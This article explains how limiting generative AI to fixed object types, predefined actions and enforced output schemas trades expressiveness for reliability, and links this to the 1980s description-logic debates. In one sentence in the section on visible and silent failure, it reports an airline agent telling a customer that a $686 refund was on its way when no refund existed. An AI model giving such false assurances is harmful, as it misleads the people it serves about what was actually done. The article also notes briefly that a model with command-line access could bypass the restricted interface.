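# Restricting generative AI to fixed object types and predefined behaviours: what it gains in reliability and costs in expressiveness

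## What it means to fix an AI system's objects and actions

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content from patterns learned in existing data. Developers often want it to operate something, such as a heating system, a company database or a robot arm. They can let the model write any command or program, or they can restrict it to a closed list. People write this list in advance, setting out the kinds of object the system can deal with, the actions it can take and the values those actions accept. The model turns a request into a selection from the list, and ordinary software checks the selection and carries it out. This makes the output easier to check, but it also rules out anything the list's writers did not foresee. How much that matters varies a good deal from one use to another.

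Most of these systems rely on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a token as roughly a word. An agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over several steps, acting on its surroundings and reacting to the results. A fixed ontology is a closed list, which people write in advance, of the kinds of thing a system can represent and how they relate. Each kind of thing on the list is an object type, such as "car", "customer" or "room". A predefined behaviour is an action or response that people write in advance and the model can only select and fill in. A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, the fields, parts or values an output must have.

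### A heating assistant with 105 commands

One example is a heating assistant for a home with a kitchen, a living room, a bathroom, a bedroom and a study. Its only object type is the room. Its two predefined behaviours are setting a room to a whole number of degrees from 10 to 29 and switching a room's heating off. When someone types "it's freezing in the study, 21 please", the model picks the action "set temperature", the room "study" and the value 21. The software confirms that the study is on the list of rooms and that 21 is within the range, then opens the radiator valve.

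The assistant can set each of the five rooms to one of 20 temperatures or to "off", so its action space contains 5 × 21 = 105 commands. A developer can try all 105 in an afternoon and check whether the right radiator responds. Sequences are harder to test because the effect of a command can depend on earlier ones. For example, a boiler that can heat one room to 29 degrees may not be able to heat all five to that temperature. There are 105³ = 1,157,625 sequences of three commands. Testing them at one per second would take 13 days, and testing every sequence of four would take almost four years.

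The list also limits only what the assistant can output. A household can phrase a request in any number of ways, so a developer who has tried all 105 commands still does not know whether the model will pick the right one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings in which developers cannot anticipate and test every use, and the requests made to the assistant remain such a domain.

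Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, built a full-size relative of this assistant and tested it on 100 simulated homes with about 140 possible actions each. Their model never writes a command. Software reads the home's register of devices and puts three multiple-choice questions to the model: which room, which device in that room, which operation on that device. Every question includes the option "none". The software multiplies the probabilities of the three best real options,

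c = p(room) × p(device, given the room) × p(operation, given room and device),

and refuses the request if c falls below 0.27. Three answers at 0.9 each give 0.73 and pass; three at 0.6 give 0.22 and do not. Arithmetic stays with the software as well, so "2 degrees cooler" in a room at 21 becomes 21 − 2 = 19 without the model doing the sum.

The researchers compared Trail with a small language model of the same family that they had trained to write commands directly. On familiar homes and phrasings, the direct-writing model was slightly better, getting 89.7% of requests exactly right against Trail's 86.2%. When the researchers altered the homes, the device names or the command format, the direct-writing model scored 69.8% and Trail 85.3%. Two kinds of request account for about three quarters of that gap. Where the answer depended on a device's current setting, Trail scored 99.5% and the direct-writing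 model 47.0%. Where the right response was to refuse for lack of information, the scores were 88.5% and 24.5%. On entirely new homes the two nearly tied, at 68.5% and 67.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having software do the arithmetic and from giving the model a working way to refuse, while selecting from a list did little to help it understand an unfamiliar home.

### What the list leaves out

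Suppose someone asks the heating assistant to keep the bedroom two degrees warmer than the study. No command on the list covers two rooms, and none stays in force after the software has executed it. If the study is at 19, the model can set the bedroom to 21, which is right for the evening. But if somebody turns the study up to 22 the next morning, the bedroom will be colder than the study.

Coverage is the share of real requests that the fixed list can express. It depends on what people ask for, so a developer cannot determine it from the list alone. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a test for smart-home agents, includes requests that fail because of a missing device, a missing capability, a physical limit or conflicting times. No assistant could satisfy those. The radiators could follow the two-degree rule, however, and a programmer could write it in a few lines. Only requests like this, which the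 equipment could serve but the list cannot express, count as losses caused by the restriction.

Designers sometimes openly accept this loss of expressiveness, the range of things a user can say, build or do within the restriction. *MetaAct* (2026) describes a method for giving agents in physical or simulated spaces rules that block unsuitable actions. A language model fills in a form from a fixed menu, and a compiler turns the form into code. This sacrifices some expressiveness but allows checks before use. The rules can't prevent failures that fall outside the menu. Computer scientists had already worked out a formal version of this trade-off for the description languages of the 1980s.

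The list limits what a system can take into account as well as what it can do. The heating assistant can represent rooms and temperatures, but not an open window, a sleeping baby or the price of electricity. The model may well interpret a sentence about the window correctly, but it can't pass that information to the software in its output. In the early 1990s, researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that studies how programs describe the world, pointed out that any description leaves things out, so choosing one means choosing what to attend to and what to ignore. They saw this as useful, because nobody can attend to everything, but also as a permanent source of error, because even flawless reasoning from an incomplete description will eventually reach a false conclusion.

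### Objects and behaviours can loosen separately

Developers usually restrict object types and behaviours together, but they can relax one restriction and keep the other. Home Assistant, an open-source platform for home automation, lets a language model act through "intents", which are predefined behaviours, on devices that the household has chosen to expose. Its built-in interface allows no administrative tasks. The owner can add behaviours without changing the list of devices. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that a script the owner writes becomes a tool that the model can call.

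In the heating example, a sixth room raises the count from 105 to 126 commands but adds no new type or behaviour. Adding the behaviour "keep one room so many degrees above another" to the original five rooms gives 100 extra commands, all still about rooms, because there are 20 ordered pairs of rooms and five possible differences, from one to five degrees. The household can now have its two-degree rule, but it can also ask for the bedroom to be warmer than the study and the study warmer than the bedroom, a contradiction that was impossible with the old commands. By contrast, adding windows as an object type without a new action would let the assistant record that a window is open but not act on it.

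### Valid and correct outputs

Fixing a system's objects and actions can guarantee that its output is valid, meaning that it obeys the schema and uses only listed types and actions. People sometimes mistake this for correctness, which means doing what the user needed. When Masood and colleagues asked Trail to make a room at 21 degrees "a bit warmer", it chose 26 where they expected 22. The thermostat accepted anything from 16 to 30, so a range check could not have caught the mistake.

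Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a small language model 200 requests to schedule meetings and forced its output into a calendar schema. All 200 outputs were valid, but only 96 were correct. In one case, the user wanted a 30-minute meeting with a colleague, and the model produced a 180-minute entry that a calendar would have accepted. Asking the model to try again helps with invalid output, because software can detect it, but does nothing for a wrong entry in the right format.

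Larger models show the same gap in a milder form. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on copying facts from documents into a schema. GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model at the time, followed the schema in 99.3% of cases, but it got only 79.8% of the individual values right, and only 46.9% of its answers had no errors. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the key had "American") and the researchers switched off the model's reasoning. They still show that a high rate of valid output is poor evidence that the values are correct.

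### Visible and silent failure

A failure is visible when the system returns an error message or a refusal, and silent when it returns a wrong result that looks right. The difference matters to software as well as to people. In experiments reported in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer a $686 refund was on its way when the database had no record of one.

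If a fixed list of commands includes a "none of these" option, the system can refuse a request outside the list, and the user knows to try something else. Without that option, the system has to match every request to a command, and carrying out the nearest one may look like success. For example, a user who wanted the two-degree rule might be told "I have set the bedroom to 21" and believe the rule was in place.

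A way to refuse helps only if the model uses it. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on requests that a simulated home could not carry out, for which the correct output was an error code. GPT-4o gave the code for 79% of single impossible requests. On 97 requests that each combined several impossible ones, it never flagged every part correctly, but with four worked examples in the prompt it did so 61.9% of the time. These models are old, and the improvement suggests that many of the failures came from not knowing what the task required.

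### Where the restriction takes hold

Developers can enforce a list in four places, and the model can ignore it in some of them but not in others. For example, a user might ask for the study to be set to 35 degrees when the maximum is 29.

| Place | What happens | Can the model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The prompt gives the range as 10 to 29; the model usually complies but may write 35 | Yes |
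| Token generation | Software blocks the tokens that would spell 35 | No |
| Check on the finished output | The model writes 35 and the software rejects it | No; the command goes no further |
| Executing software | The controller has no setting above 29 | No |

Instructing a model to follow a schema works most of the time. Singh and colleagues put their schema in the prompt, but even a 99.3% success rate would mean seven invalid outputs in every thousand. Constrained decoding makes such outputs impossible by blocking tokens during generation. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) extends the idea from format to circumstances. In its simulated household, the model is offered "grab" only when it has a free hand and is next to the object. Home Assistant instead checks the model's values against a schema after generation, and reports back to the model when a tool cannot complete its task. *Bounded Semantic Planning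 and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) presents a system for querying company databases that puts the limit in the compiler, the software that builds the query. The model can name only items from an approved vocabulary, and the compiler can reject a plan.

All of this holds only when the model acts through the interface that the developer has restricted. A model that can also open a command line on the same computer may be able to control the boiler without using that interface.

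### Temporary support or lasting value

Some people expect better models to make fixed lists unnecessary, since the lists exist because models invent devices and get sums wrong. In *AI agents for the smart home* (2024), Home Assistant called its own fixed interface "just one approach", which might not suit every model, and let other developers substitute theirs. If the expectation is right, the advantage in accuracy should shrink as models improve, and developers should be able to lengthen or drop their lists without losing reliability. The results from Trail cannot settle this, because they come from a model small enough to run inside the home.

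The other expectation is that the restriction has lasting value, because part of its benefit does not depend on the model's skill. The owner of the heating assistant can read through the 105 commands and see that none of them unlocks the front door. That stays true however skilled the model is, and even if someone tricks it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) places "least privilege", the rule that a system should have only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. If this expectation is right, limits on actions should remain in use even where an unrestricted model makes fewer mistakes.

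Home Assistant's more recent practice doesn't fully match either expectation. Its AI tools can now manage the platform itself as well as the devices, and there are many more of them than in 2024. Home Assistant groups the tools into sets, some of which work only for administrators.

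## The trade-off in description languages of the 1980s

The disagreement over whether such restrictions are worth keeping predates generative AI. In the 1980s it concerned description languages, which were artificial languages for writing definitions from which a program could draw logical conclusions. Users could define as many types as they liked, but only with the constructs, or ways of combining terms, that the designers had provided. Adding a construct made more definitions possible but could also make the program's work harder, and researchers were able to prove how much harder.

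### Sorting types by their definitions

Suppose someone defines a parent as a person with at least one child, and a grandparent as a person with at least one child who is a parent. Every grandparent is then a parent, even though nobody has stated this. A program that infers it can file "grandparent" under "parent" and apply to grandparents whatever it has stored about parents. This relation is called subsumption. Type A subsumes type B if the definitions alone guarantee that every B is an A.

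*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) examined how long a program needs to answer such questions. Speed mattered because larger programs, for diagnosis or planning, would need the answers while they ran. The paper's test case was a small language called FL, which uses four constructs to combine atoms (undefined words such as "person"). Its expressions describe either types of individual or relations between individuals, called roles, such as "child" or "friend". In the table, E[c] is the set of individuals of type c, and E[r] is the set of pairs that the role r links.

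| Construct | Example | Plain English | What it picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND person male) | a male person | individuals in both E[person] and E[male] |
| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | something whose children are all doctors | every x such that each y with (x, y) in E[child] is in E[doctor] |
| SOME | (SOME child) | something with at least one child | every x with at least one pair (x, y) in E[child] |
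| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | the role "son" | the pairs (x, y) in E[child] with y in E[male] |

Type A subsumes type B exactly when every individual that fits B also fits A, no matter which individuals exist or how they are related. The language FL includes an operator called RESTR, short for role restriction, which narrows a role to certain individuals. FL⁻ is FL without RESTR.

Here is a definition that both languages can express:

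(AND person (ALL child doctor))

It describes a person whose children are all doctors. People without children also qualify, since they have no child who isn't a doctor. The next definition needs role restriction:

(AND person (SOME child) (ALL (RESTR child male) lawyer) (ALL (RESTR child female) doctor))

FL⁻ cannot fully describe a person with at least one child, whose sons are all lawyers and whose daughters are all doctors. Someone using FL⁻ could add "son" as a new atom, but the program could not infer that sons are children.

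### The cost of one construct

In FL⁻, a program can check whether A subsumes B by matching their parts. It first removes nested ANDs from both definitions and merges ALLs that have the same role. Then it looks for a counterpart in B to each part of A. An atom or a SOME must appear in B unchanged. For a part such as (ALL child doctor), B must contain an ALL with the role "child" and a type that "doctor" subsumes, such as (ALL child (AND doctor rich)). Brachman and Levesque proved that this method always gives the right answer and that the number of steps grows with n², where n is the length of the longer definition, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

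With role restriction added, matching parts no longer works. Take this definition in FL:

(AND person (ALL (RESTR child (SOME pet)) happy) (ALL (RESTR child (ALL pet dog)) happy))

The definition describes a person whose children with pets are all happy, and whose children with no pets other than dogs are all happy. Children with pets are happy by the first condition, and children without pets are happy by the second, since they have no pets other than dogs. All the children are therefore happy, so "a person whose children are all happy" subsumes the definition. The matching method would look for a part beginning "ALL child", find only the two narrower roles, and wrongly return no.

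FL has no words for "or" and "not", but here the program has to reason as if it had both. It must show that the conclusion holds both for children with pets and for children without. If a definition also depends on whether each child has a car, there are four kinds of child to consider, and with n such questions there are 2ⁿ. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability*, illustrate this growth with equations. If x − y = 1, and either x + 2y = 4 or 3x − y = 7, one has to solve both versions, which give y = 1 and y = 2, to learn that y is positive. Thirty such either-or statements give about a billion versions. A computer that handles a million per second would finish in 18 minutes, but with sixty statements it would need about 36,500 years.

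For many definitions, a program can take shortcuts instead of checking the cases one at a time. The 1984 proof concerns shortcuts that work for every definition. Brachman and Levesque showed how to quickly translate any formula built from true-or-false statements into FL, so that answering a subsumption question shows whether some combination of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast general method for FL would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem, and with it thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. This is what "intractable" means here. It assumes that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe this, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). It was still unproved in December 2026, when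 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

### What a language lets its users leave unsaid

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, built a general argument on this result. They wanted a system to report whatever follows from the information it holds. If people may write that information in first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical logic, no program can always decide what follows. If the language leaves out "every" and "some", a program can always decide, but the problem is still intractable. A mathematician with an open problem may accept waiting months for an answer, but Levesque and Brachman asked readers to imagine a robot that needs to know whether it is raining, or where its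 umbrella is, before it can act. If the part of its software that answers such questions gets stuck, the robot cannot act.

Faster computers would help, but they would not guarantee an answer. A time limit would guarantee one, but it might be "unknown" only because the program had run out of time, and users could no longer predict the system's conclusions from the information alone. The remaining option was to restrict what people could write in the language.

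Levesque and Brachman observe that expressive power depends largely on what a language lets its users leave unsaid. Their example is a university database that lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A program can find out how many there are by counting the rows. In first-order logic, one could add that csc148 or csc149, or both, are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only one with an odd number. The answer is now three, because the odd number rules out csc149 and leaves csc148. The program has to reason by elimination to reach that answer, since counting is no longer enough. An ordinary database avoids this difficulty because it cannot express "one or the other", but that also prevents it from recording partial knowledge.

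Brachman and Levesque argued that every description language trades expressiveness against tractability. They thought designers should find out which additions make reasoning much harder, rather than assume that the smallest language is best. For example, they reported in their 1984 paper that FL⁻ remains tractable with both minimum numbers and chains of roles added, which are enough to define "a person with at least two grandchildren".

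Designers could not judge constructs one at a time, however. In *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK* (1988), Nebel examined the language of BACK, a system developed in Berlin. FL⁻ stays tractable with either minimum and maximum numbers or a construct for combining roles, but not with both. Suppose a committee must have a treasurer who speaks at least three languages and a secretary who speaks at most one. One person cannot hold both posts. With many posts and conditions like these, finding the smallest possible committee means working out which posts the same person could hold, and the number of possible groupings grows very quickly. Nebel's proof also covered KANDOR, a system whose designer had believed it to be tractable.

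### Doyle and Patil's objection

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, accepted the mathematics and rejected the recommendation. They argued that a language restricted enough to be fast in every application would be unable to state the definitions that many applications need. They listed ten groups of such definitions, several with medical examples:

- Essential hypertension is high blood pressure that has none of the known causes, such as kidney or hormonal disease. The definition needs "not".
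- A person is at risk of infection if they have been in contact with someone who is infected or at risk. The definition needs "or", and it refers to itself.

Two further examples concern the information the program may use to sort types. The restricted languages could define a treatable disease as a disease for which a treatment exists. But the sorting program used only definitions, and whether a given disease has a treatment is a medical fact, not part of its definition. The program could not file a bacterial infection under "treatable disease" unless somebody wrote "treatable" into the infection's definition. Doyle and Patil also wanted to specify that a disease of a part is a disease of the whole, so that the program would file diseases of the nephron, the kidney's filtering unit, under kidney disease.

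When a language cannot define a type that users need, they can enter it as an atom and classify it by hand, or build something outside the language. Doyle and Patil described two medical programs, XPLAIN, which explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, and ABEL, which explained disorders of the body's acid balance. The original versions used the same notion of cause and shared some software. When developers rewrote them in NIKL, a restricted language of the period, each team invented its own way of representing causes, which the system could not check, and the programs were no longer compatible.

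Their most striking figure is that in the NIKL version of ABEL, the program could sort fewer than a third of the types by their definitions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest include types that no language could define. Nobody can give exact conditions for being a dog or a table, and medicine has many such types. Doyle and Patil did not say how many of ABEL's types were unsortable because of the restriction. NIKL was also an odd test of a policy meant to secure speed, since its sorting program could take exponential time in the worst case. The ABEL example therefore shows what users lose with a less expressive language, but not what they would gain if that language were reliably fast.

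Doyle and Patil's other main argument was that the worst case is the wrong standard. NIKL usually responded quickly in practice. People can interrupt a program that takes too long, and few applications are so critical that one late answer is a disaster. Levesque and Brachman had already objected that nobody knew what an average case looked like. Doyle and Patil answered that developers could keep records of running times. Later experience supports Doyle and Patil on this point. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, programs may work well on the instances of hard problems that people actually care about.

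Designers could also avoid the worst case by letting the program miss some conclusions. BACK did this, and Nebel thought it acceptable for uses such as generating text, where an occasional omission does little harm. But a program that fails to find a subsumption returns the same "no" as one that has shown there is none. A search of medical records could therefore miss a patient with a kidney disease without alerting the doctor. A complete method in a restricted language rules out this kind of silent failure.

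### Medical terminologies and the EL family

Large medical terminologies eventually used restricted languages with a different choice of constructs. One of these, EL, keeps AND but replaces ALL with a stronger form of SOME that also specifies the type of the thing, as in "an injury with some location that is an upper limb". Users can also add general statements of the form "every C is a D". EL cannot express "a person whose children are all doctors", which was easy in FL⁻. It also cannot describe anything by what it lacks, so it cannot express the argument about children without pets.

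*Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) reported that subsumption in EL remains tractable even with these general statements. In FL₀, which has only AND and ALL, subsumption becomes intractable as soon as definitions can refer to one another by name, even if none of them is circular. Since FL⁻ contains both constructs, the 1984 tractability result holds only for definitions written out in full, and real terminologies build definitions on other definitions. Baader and colleagues then found several constructs that could be added to EL while keeping subsumption polynomial. The extended language, EL++, is the basis of the web standard OWL 2 EL. According to *EL Embeddings* (2019), it is widely used for the Gene Ontology and for SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records.

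These languages handle Doyle and Patil's examples better. The rule about infection needs only two general statements, both of which EL can express: everyone in contact with an infected person is at risk, and everyone in contact with a person at risk is at risk. These statements don't fully define who is at risk, because they leave open whether someone could be at risk for another reason, but they are enough to find the people at risk through contact. The treatable diseases are no longer a problem either, since "every bacterial infection has some treatment" is also a general statement.

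EL++ can also state the rule about nephrons and kidneys, that what affects a part affects the whole. SNOMED CT's developers, however, had imitated the rule by creating three types for each body part. For the hand, these were the entire hand, a part of the hand, and a "hand structure" that covered both, and they filed "finger structure" under "hand part". Doyle and Patil had complained about this kind of workaround. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues (2007), in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, argued for stating the rule directly in a more expressive language. They found that this made errors in writing definitions less likely and did not slow the reasoning, so in this case the loss of expressiveness had brought no benefit.

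EL++ cannot define essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure with no known cause, because it lacks "not". *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) points out that adding "not" makes subsumption ExpTime-complete, so provably no polynomial-time method can decide it, whether or not P equals NP. The lack of "not" affects real entries in SNOMED CT, such as the types for concussion with and without loss of consciousness, which Schulz, Markó and Suntisrivaraporn (2008) analysed. Still, adding "not" would help less than it seems to, because a record that mentions no cause of high blood pressure does not establish that there is none. A strictly logical program could conclude that the hypertension is essential only after a doctor had recorded that the known causes were absent, and that doctor could as easily enter the diagnosis.

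Doyle and Patil had also suggested limiting the use of computationally demanding constructs instead of leaving them out. In *Pushing the EL Envelope Further* (2008), Baader, Brandt and Lutz similarly added two more features to EL++ and kept it tractable by restricting how users may combine them. Without this restriction, no program can decide subsumption in every case.

Some limits on a terminology come from its file format rather than its logic. SNOMED CT stored its definitions in a format that could not hold some of the richer ones, and in *Description Logic Enhancements*, SNOMED International, which maintains the terminology, proposed giving the sorting program richer definitions than the format allowed. It adopted OWL, the family of web standards that includes OWL 2 EL. *Concept Definitions Represented in OWL* explains that this lets the organisation choose a set of constructs for current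 releases and extend it later. Levesque and Brachman were right that large systems would need restricted languages, but the early ones left out too much, as Doyle and Patil argued, and finding a better selection of constructs took about twenty years.

### Computing time and error

Generative AI has no counterpart to the theorem about FL. Intractability in FL is a property of the problem, so it applies to every program on every computer. If a program has to check every case, doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more yes-or-no question in the same time. Giving a language model a longer list of actions mainly increases its errors, which researchers can measure only for a particular model and set of requests. Trail's lead of about 15 percentage points in altered homes is one such measurement, and a better model could reduce or reverse that lead.

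The restrictions also have different benefits. FL⁻ gave its users a method that was always right, but a language model choosing among 105 heating commands can still pick the wrong room.

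## Forcing a language model's output into a fixed format

A developer can at least guarantee that the model names a room on the list by using constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens as the model writes. Since 2024, researchers have debated whether the technique also makes models worse at working out what to write.

### From schema to allowed tokens

Developers often ask for output in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a field name. A command for the heating assistant might look like this:

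{"room": "study", "temperature": 21}

The schema requires exactly two fields, a room chosen from five names and a whole number from 10 to 29. Before the model starts writing, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are valid. Before each new token, a program called a parser compares the text so far with the grammar and returns the tokens that could come next. The output has to start with an opening brace. When the model reaches the room field, the next token has to begin one of the five names, and if the model writes "b", only the rest of "bathroom" or "bedroom" can follow.

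The software then changes the model's probabilities. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which researchers call masking, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one again. If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, given the request and the text so far, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) / Z if t is allowed, and q(t) = 0 if it is not,

where Z is the sum of p over all the allowed tokens. The software picks a token using q, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

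*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that masking works with any model that writes token by token, as long as the software can read the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Services such as OpenAI's did not give customers those probabilities, so customers could not add masking themselves.

### Where the blocked probability goes

Suppose an online shop lets a model choose between two actions, "refund" and "cancel", and a customer writes in to change a delivery address. The model gives "refund" a probability of 0.2, "cancel" 0.3, and answers not on the list, such as "change address", the remaining 0.5. Masking removes the unlisted answers and divides the other probabilities by their sum, Z = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so "refund" rises to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and "cancel" to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The output is always a valid action, but the shop will cancel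 the order six times out of ten and refund it the other four, when the customer only wanted to change the address.

This is why a list needs a "none of these" entry. The prompt also has to explain what the entry is for. If it does, and the model moves the whole 0.5 there, "none of these" becomes the most probable choice. If the developer adds the entry to the grammar but doesn't mention it in the prompt, the model might give it only 0.05, which rescales to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

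Rescaling also hides how much probability the model put on answers the shop doesn't offer. Here it was half, as the low value of Z showed, but the rescaled probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 look like an ordinary close decision. Software with access to Z could refuse the request when Z is low.

### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

A grammar can allow a token even when the model is unlikely to finish validly after it. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and the grammar allows both. Without the grammar's constraint, the model would reach a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Out of 1,000 unconstrained outputs, 900 would begin with A, of which 9 would be valid, and 100 would begin with B, of which 90 would be valid. B therefore begins 90 of the 99 valid outputs, or about 91%.

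Masking blocks nothing at the first step, so the model produces A 90% of the time. Masking then forces the text into an ending that the model would have reached once in a hundred attempts.

One way to avoid this is to let the model write freely and throw away anything invalid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this rejection sampling and says its inefficiency led people to constrained decoding. In the example, rejection sampling would choose B 91% of the time, as it should, but would need about ten attempts for each valid output. To correct the probabilities exactly during writing, the model would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that a valid ending follows. That gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, the right ratio of one to ten. In practice nobody knows those chances, because calculating them means adding up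 the probabilities of every possible valid ending.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead estimate the probability that a partial output will turn out valid. They collected 1,000 free outputs for each grammar, recorded the parser's position at every token, and trained a small model to predict validity from that position. On database queries and formulas about binary numbers, the corrected probabilities were roughly four to five times closer to the language model's original distribution over valid outputs than those from plain masking, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. The correction made generation at most 25% slower. *GrammarRL* (2026) retrains the language model to suit its grammar, which raised scores under masking by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

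### OpenAI's Structured Outputs

OpenAI built masking into its service in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported a test on complicated schemas in which a new version of GPT-4o with masking followed the schema every time, while a GPT-4 model from the previous year did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand complicated schemas, and it scored 93% without masking, so masking accounted for only the last seven percentage points of the improvement.

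OpenAI also faced a version of the trade-off from the 1980s. It chose a kind of grammar that can describe parts nested inside parts of the same kind to any depth, such as a section of a web page that contains further sections, which simpler methods generally can't do. But to keep the system fast, OpenAI supported only some features of the standard schema language, and a complex new schema could still take up to a minute to prepare.

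The guarantee has exceptions. An output that reaches its length limit may stop halfway through, and the model may depart from the schema to refuse an unsafe request, in which case a separate field tells the software. The refusal exception does not help the customer with the new address, because that request is safe. A developer can allow an empty value for missing information, as OpenAI did for due dates in an example that extracts tasks from meeting notes.

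### The first dispute over reasoning

In the same month, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that required formats made models reason worse. They tested models on school maths problems, a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, and questions about who holds which object after a series of swaps. The models answered either in free text or in a format with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. When the prompt asked for JSON, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 48.9% on maths and from 70.1% to 28.0% on the letter puzzle. Only 0.15% of its JSON outputs on the puzzle were unreadable, so broken formatting cannot explain that loss. Claude 3 Haiku's drop on maths, from 86.5% to 23.4%, is weaker evidence, because 60% of its JSON outputs were unreadable.

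Some of the drop in accuracy came from the order of the fields. On the letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a mode that produced JSON without enforcing a particular schema, always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. It scored under 2%. GPT-4o mini did much better with OpenAI's new schema enforcement, scoring 91.7% on maths, against 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on the letter puzzle, against 83.1%.

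Replying for .txt, a company that works on constrained decoding, Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the free and formatted prompts were different. One of the formatted prompts told Llama 3 to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt used the same JSON prompt for both conditions, masking raised the model's letter score from 73% to 77%.

Kurt had a commercial interest in the result, but Castillo (2024) reproduced it for Llama 3 in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. He then tested GPT-4o mini and found a drop in scores that better prompts did not remove. On the object swaps, the model scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. When he added three worked examples to the prompt, it scored 92.7% in free text and 65.9% with the schema.

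### The cost of asking and the cost of masking

These early studies often requested a format in the prompt and applied masking at the same time. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two in *The Format Tax*. They first compared free answers with answers in a requested format, then kept the request the same and switched masking on. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. The reasoning tests covered competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. If an output broke the format, they tried to extract its answer anyway, so that the score would reflect reasoning rather than formatting.

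For the open models, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues trace the loss to changes in how much the models wrote. About 71% of formatted outputs were shorter than the free answer to the same question, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. When five models had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, their scores for writing quality also fell, by 5 to 16 points, and removing the LaTeX commands before judging barely changed this.

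Recent closed models behaved differently. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. For closed models, each figure is the average across the three reasoning tests with JSON.

| Study | Models | Asking for the format | Adding masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, four formats | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +2.4 |
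| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano | +4.7 | −3.2 |

All three closed models did at least as well with masked JSON as in free text. Much of the gain came from the logic puzzles, where the template seems to have made the models work more systematically. But with masked XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths because it wrote placeholders for a solution instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on JSON.

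*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the main cause of lost accuracy was masking, not the request for JSON. Across three open models, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4. Masking then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Because models differ this much, Lee and colleagues' average of 1.6 points is a poor guide to any particular one, and developers have to measure the effect on the model they intend to use.

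Recent closed models may not be immune either. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, lost 36 points. The paper's explanation is that a format takes up some of a model's capacity, which matters only when the task already stretches the model. If that is right, the models with near-zero losses had capacity to spare on those tests, and a harder task could bring the loss back.

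### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If reasoning and formatting at the same time causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is to do them one after the other. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model reason in free text until it produces a trigger token, which switches on masking and restricts it to writing the final answer in the required format. In one of their examples, Llama 3 8B worked out in free text that a dancer's partner was Helga, then, with masking on, wrote the answer as option A, as the question required.

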